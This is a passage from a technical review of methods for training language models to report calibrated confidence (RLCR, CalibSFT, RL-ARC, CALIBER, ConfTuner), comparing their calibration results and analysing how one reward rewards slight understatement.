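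The proof concerns the speed of learning. The weak push still points in the right direction, so longer training might eventually spread the values out. The proof also treats each situation separately. A real model uses the same parameters everywhere, so learning to write 50 on one question could make 50 more likely on others. But the proof explains how bunching can last through a training run of ordinary length, here 160 steps.

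The trained model's confidence also changed too little with difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Together with the ECE on each test, these figures imply that the model was underconfident on MATH-500, with average confidence of about 84 percent and accuracy of 91 percent, and far too confident on MinervaMath, with average confidence of about 74 percent and accuracy of 52 percent.

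Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their further claim that RLCR does not teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. They base this on AUROC falling during training from above 0.70 to below 0.70, both with RLCR and with two similar methods. But on eight maths benchmarks, RLCR raised Qwen3-8B's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The training figures may look worse because the software discarded questions where all eight responses were right or all were wrong, which are probably the easiest to separate.

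### Spreading the values before reinforcement learning

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, before reinforcement learning begins. Qwen3-8B first answers each of about 37,000 maths problems 50 times. Each response then gets a new confidence figure, halfway between the model's success rate q on the problem and the correctness z of that response:

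target = 0.5q + 0.5z

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, q is 0.6, so the correct responses get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30, and the average target is still 0.60. Many problems are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses are right or all are wrong, so 61 percent of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore select the same number of examples for each of 100 target values. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

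Training by imitation avoids the weak push on rare values. When a model learns to copy a single number, the push towards that number is 1 minus its current probability, so a number that the model writes 1 percent of the time gets a push of 0.99.

Starting RLCR from the prepared model gave these results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight maths tests and eight tests of other kinds:

| | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC | Share of top three values, other tests |
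|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 | 66% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 | 10% |

Accuracy also rose by almost 2 points. CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC with four other reinforcement learning methods too, and repeating two of the five comparisons with different random seeds gave similar results.

After this training, the model used about 95 of the 101 available values on an average non-maths test, though it probably didn't need so many. When Wang and colleagues allowed only multiples of 0.05, maths AUROC was 0.861, practically the same as on the finer scale. On a scale of 0–9 it was 0.841, which is still higher than RLCR achieved on the finest scale without the preparation. The model mostly ignored the finest scale in that case, so using the available levels well apparently matters more than having many of them.

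Wang and colleagues trained another version on the original mix of targets instead of equal numbers of each. After the supervised stage, this model gave 92 percent of its answers one of three values, yet its Brier score (0.166 against 0.173) and AUROC (0.817 against 0.799) were slightly better than the balanced model's. This also shows that a model can write many different numbers without having better information about its answers. It doesn't refute the method, because the wider spread is supposed to help during the reinforcement learning that follows.

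### Adding reasoning confidence to the reward

RLCR scores only confidence in the answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state confidence in its reasoning as well. With a for answer confidence and r for reasoning confidence, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4(a − r)² if the answer is correct
- −a² − 0.15r² if the answer is wrong

The extra terms penalise a gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and penalise high reasoning confidence when it is wrong. The paper's default weights are 0.4 and 0.15.

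After training on maths, calibration improved over RLCR in three models, most clearly on unfamiliar tests of reasoning and factual knowledge:

| Model | Tests | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unfamiliar | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unfamiliar | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
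| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | Unfamiliar | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Average accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR in every row.

However, a model that maximizes this reward understates its confidence. Let v and w be the weights for correct and wrong answers, and p the true chance that the answer is correct. The average loss, apart from the fixed credit for correctness, is

p[(1 − a)² + v(a − r)²] + (1 − p)[a² + wr²]

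For any given a, the best reasoning confidence is

r = a × vp / (vp + w(1 − p))

which is below a unless p is 1. Substituting this back gives the best answer confidence:

a = p / (1 + K), where K = vp × w(1 − p) / (vp + w(1 − p))

Since K is positive for any p between 0 and 1, a is always lower than p. The reason is that r should be close to a if the answer turns out to be right and close to 0 if it turns out to be wrong. Lowering a makes that conflict cheaper. With both weights at 1 and a true probability of 0.5, K is 0.25 and the model does best by reporting 0.4. The paper's weights have a much smaller effect:

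| True chance of being correct | Best answer confidence, paper's weights | Best reasoning confidence, paper's weights | Best answer confidence, both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 34.5% | 40.0% |
| 75% | 72.6% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 82.6% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.7% |

The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning steps are sound, so the reasoning confidence r that earns the most reward depends only on p and is a lower version of the answer confidence. If a model reached a right answer through reasoning it knew to be faulty, reporting an honest low r would reduce its reward. Lee and Lee report that reasoning confidence became better calibrated, but they had a judge model decide whether the reasoning supported the correct answer, which is nearly the same as judging whether the answer was correct.

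### How much of RL-ARC's gain comes from understatement

With the paper's weights, the understatement never exceeds 2.8 percentage points. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar tests, so lowering every confidence figure by that much would help, but it could explain only about half of Qwen3-8B's improvement in ECE from 0.22 to 0.17. It would improve the Brier score by at most about 0.011, roughly a third of the reported gain of 0.03. It could not raise AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence figures.

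The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, where Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.35. Accuracy was 11 percent in both cases, so average confidence must have fallen by roughly 11 points, far more than the formula predicts. On GPQA, ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.05, but a 5-point rise in accuracy probably explains much of that change.

Setting either weight to zero makes K zero, so the best strategy no longer involves understatement. On unfamiliar tests, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15 when trained with only the penalty for wrong answers, slightly better than the 0.16 with the full reward. With only the term for correct answers, its ECE was 0.21, about the same as with RLCR. The penalty for wrong answers therefore seems to produce the calibration gain, even when the best strategy involves no understatement.

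But a model may not find the best strategy. If it tends to write nearly the same number for both kinds of confidence, a penalty on one also lowers the other. If a and r were always equal, the penalty for wrong answers alone would make the model report 46.5 percent when the true probability is 50 percent.

Lee and Lee also tried six pairs of weights. For three of them, the formula gives an understatement of 2.4 to 3.5 points when the true probability is 50 percent, and ECE was 0.16 or 0.17. For the other three, it gives 1.4 to 1.8 points, and ECE was 0.19 or 0.20. This suggests that understatement contributes to lower ECE, although the differences in ECE are larger than the formula alone would produce.

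As a further control, they shuffled RL-ARC's confidence figures at random among the answers. This kept the overall level of confidence but removed any information about which answers were right. On unfamiliar tests, the Brier score was 0.28 for RLCR, 0.27 for the shuffled figures and 0.26 for the intact ones, so about half of the gain over RLCR remained after shuffling.

Much of the gain in Qwen2.5-7B probably came from generally lower confidence, caused by the formula or by other effects of the penalty, since the model's AUROC did not improve. Lower confidence explains less of the gain in Qwen3-8B, where AUROC also rose. Lowering RLCR's own confidence figures by a few points and repeating the comparison would show more clearly how much of each gain it explains.

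### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also state its confidence before it starts to reason. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that confidence stated before reasoning should predict something different from confidence stated after answering. Before reasoning, the model has only the question to go on, so they train it to predict its success rate over several attempts. After it answers, they train it to predict whether that answer is correct. If five of eight attempts succeed, the target before reasoning is 0.625 for all eight, and the target after answering is 1 for the five correct attempts and 0 for the other three.

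When the researchers trained everything together, the confidence figures written before reasoning also bunched, collapsing to a handful of values early on and never recovering. All attempts at a question have the same target before reasoning, so if the model writes 90 every time, every attempt gets the same reward for that figure and the model has no difference in reward to learn from. The researchers solved this by first training only the confidence before reasoning, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter model.

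On held-out maths problems, the smaller model's ECE for confidence after reasoning was 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. In the larger model the gap almost disappeared (0.022 against 0.029), and RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. Finlay and colleagues also used these problems to choose which saved version of each model to test, so the maths results probably make every method look slightly better than it is.

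The researchers also swapped the two targets to test whether it matters which target goes with which position. With the targets swapped, the smaller model did about as well on maths, but both models had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar tests. The larger model's ECE on GPQA was 0.143 with the swap and 0.025 without it. Part of that difference may come from the training schedule, since the swapped version spent 400 steps on the first stage and the larger CALIBER model spent 100.

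On unfamiliar tests, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after writing a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. These changes were in the right direction, but the model's final confidence was mostly set before it began answering.

### Training on the number tokens

Other methods work directly on the probabilities of the numbers a model could write. ConfTuner, which Yibo Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, calculates the Brier score for every possible confidence value and averages these scores, weighted by the model's token probabilities. Training lowers that average without sampling a number.

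ConfTuner doesn't depend on whether a rare value happens to be sampled, but its push towards that value is still weak. In the earlier example, where a model writes 50 only 1 percent of the time, the push towards 50 is still 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2025, because reinforcement learning uses sampling to estimate the same average that ConfTuner computes directly. A model whose confidence values start out bunched would therefore probably benefit from imitation training before ConfTuner too.

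Imitation depends on good labels. LoVeC, a 2026 method by Caiqi Zhang and colleagues for long answers, gets its labels from a judge model that scores statements. Wang and colleagues built similar labels for maths by having a judge score each response from 0 to 10. About 68 percent of the labels fell in the top or bottom tenth of the scale. A model trained on them had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.80 and 0.18 for a model trained on the CalibSFT targets. LoVeC was not designed for short maths answers, so this comparison tests the labels more than the method.

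Labels can also be rounded. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats a rounded label as a range. A measurement reported as 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 up to 1.25. Ordinary training teaches the model to write exactly 1.2, while the paper's method raises the total probability of all the numbers in the range.

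The calculation is fast because neighbouring numbers share their leading digits. Every whole number from 440 to 449 begins with 44, so on a three-digit scale the probability of the range is the probability of writing 4 and then 4, and the last digit gets no training signal. A range whose numbers have different leading digits takes more steps, but the software only has to follow the digits of its two endpoints.

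Yan and colleagues apply the method to molecular measurements and the running times of programs, not to stated confidence. It would suit confidence labels that are themselves bands, such as a hit rate known only to be between 85 and 94 percent, because the model would no longer learn to copy a round number from the middle of the band. But a model that already puts nearly all its probability on 90 satisfies that label, so the loss would not push it towards 87. Teaching finer distinctions would require labels with different, overlapping ranges.

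### New tasks and larger models

All four reinforcement learning studies found better calibration than correctness-only training on tasks that the models had not trained on. These are the average ECEs on those tasks:

| Study | Model | Correctness only | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.17 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.18 (CalibSFT, then RLCR) |
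| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 (RL-ARC) |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.16 (CALIBER) |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 (CALIBER) |

The studies used different tests and training questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the newer methods against each other. RLCR's results on Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.31, a gap larger than most of the newer methods' improvements over it.

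The evidence that RLCR improves calibration on new tasks is fairly strong, since separate groups found the improvement in several model families. CalibSFT and RL-ARC have less support, because each comes from a single paper whose models have at most about 8 billion parameters. CALIBER is the only newer method with results from a larger model. Its advantage over RLCR on new tasks was 0.06 on that model, about half the 0.13 on the smaller one. The two models have different architectures, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

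Obscure facts remain the hardest case. On SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model answered about 5 percent of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of roughly 45 percent.
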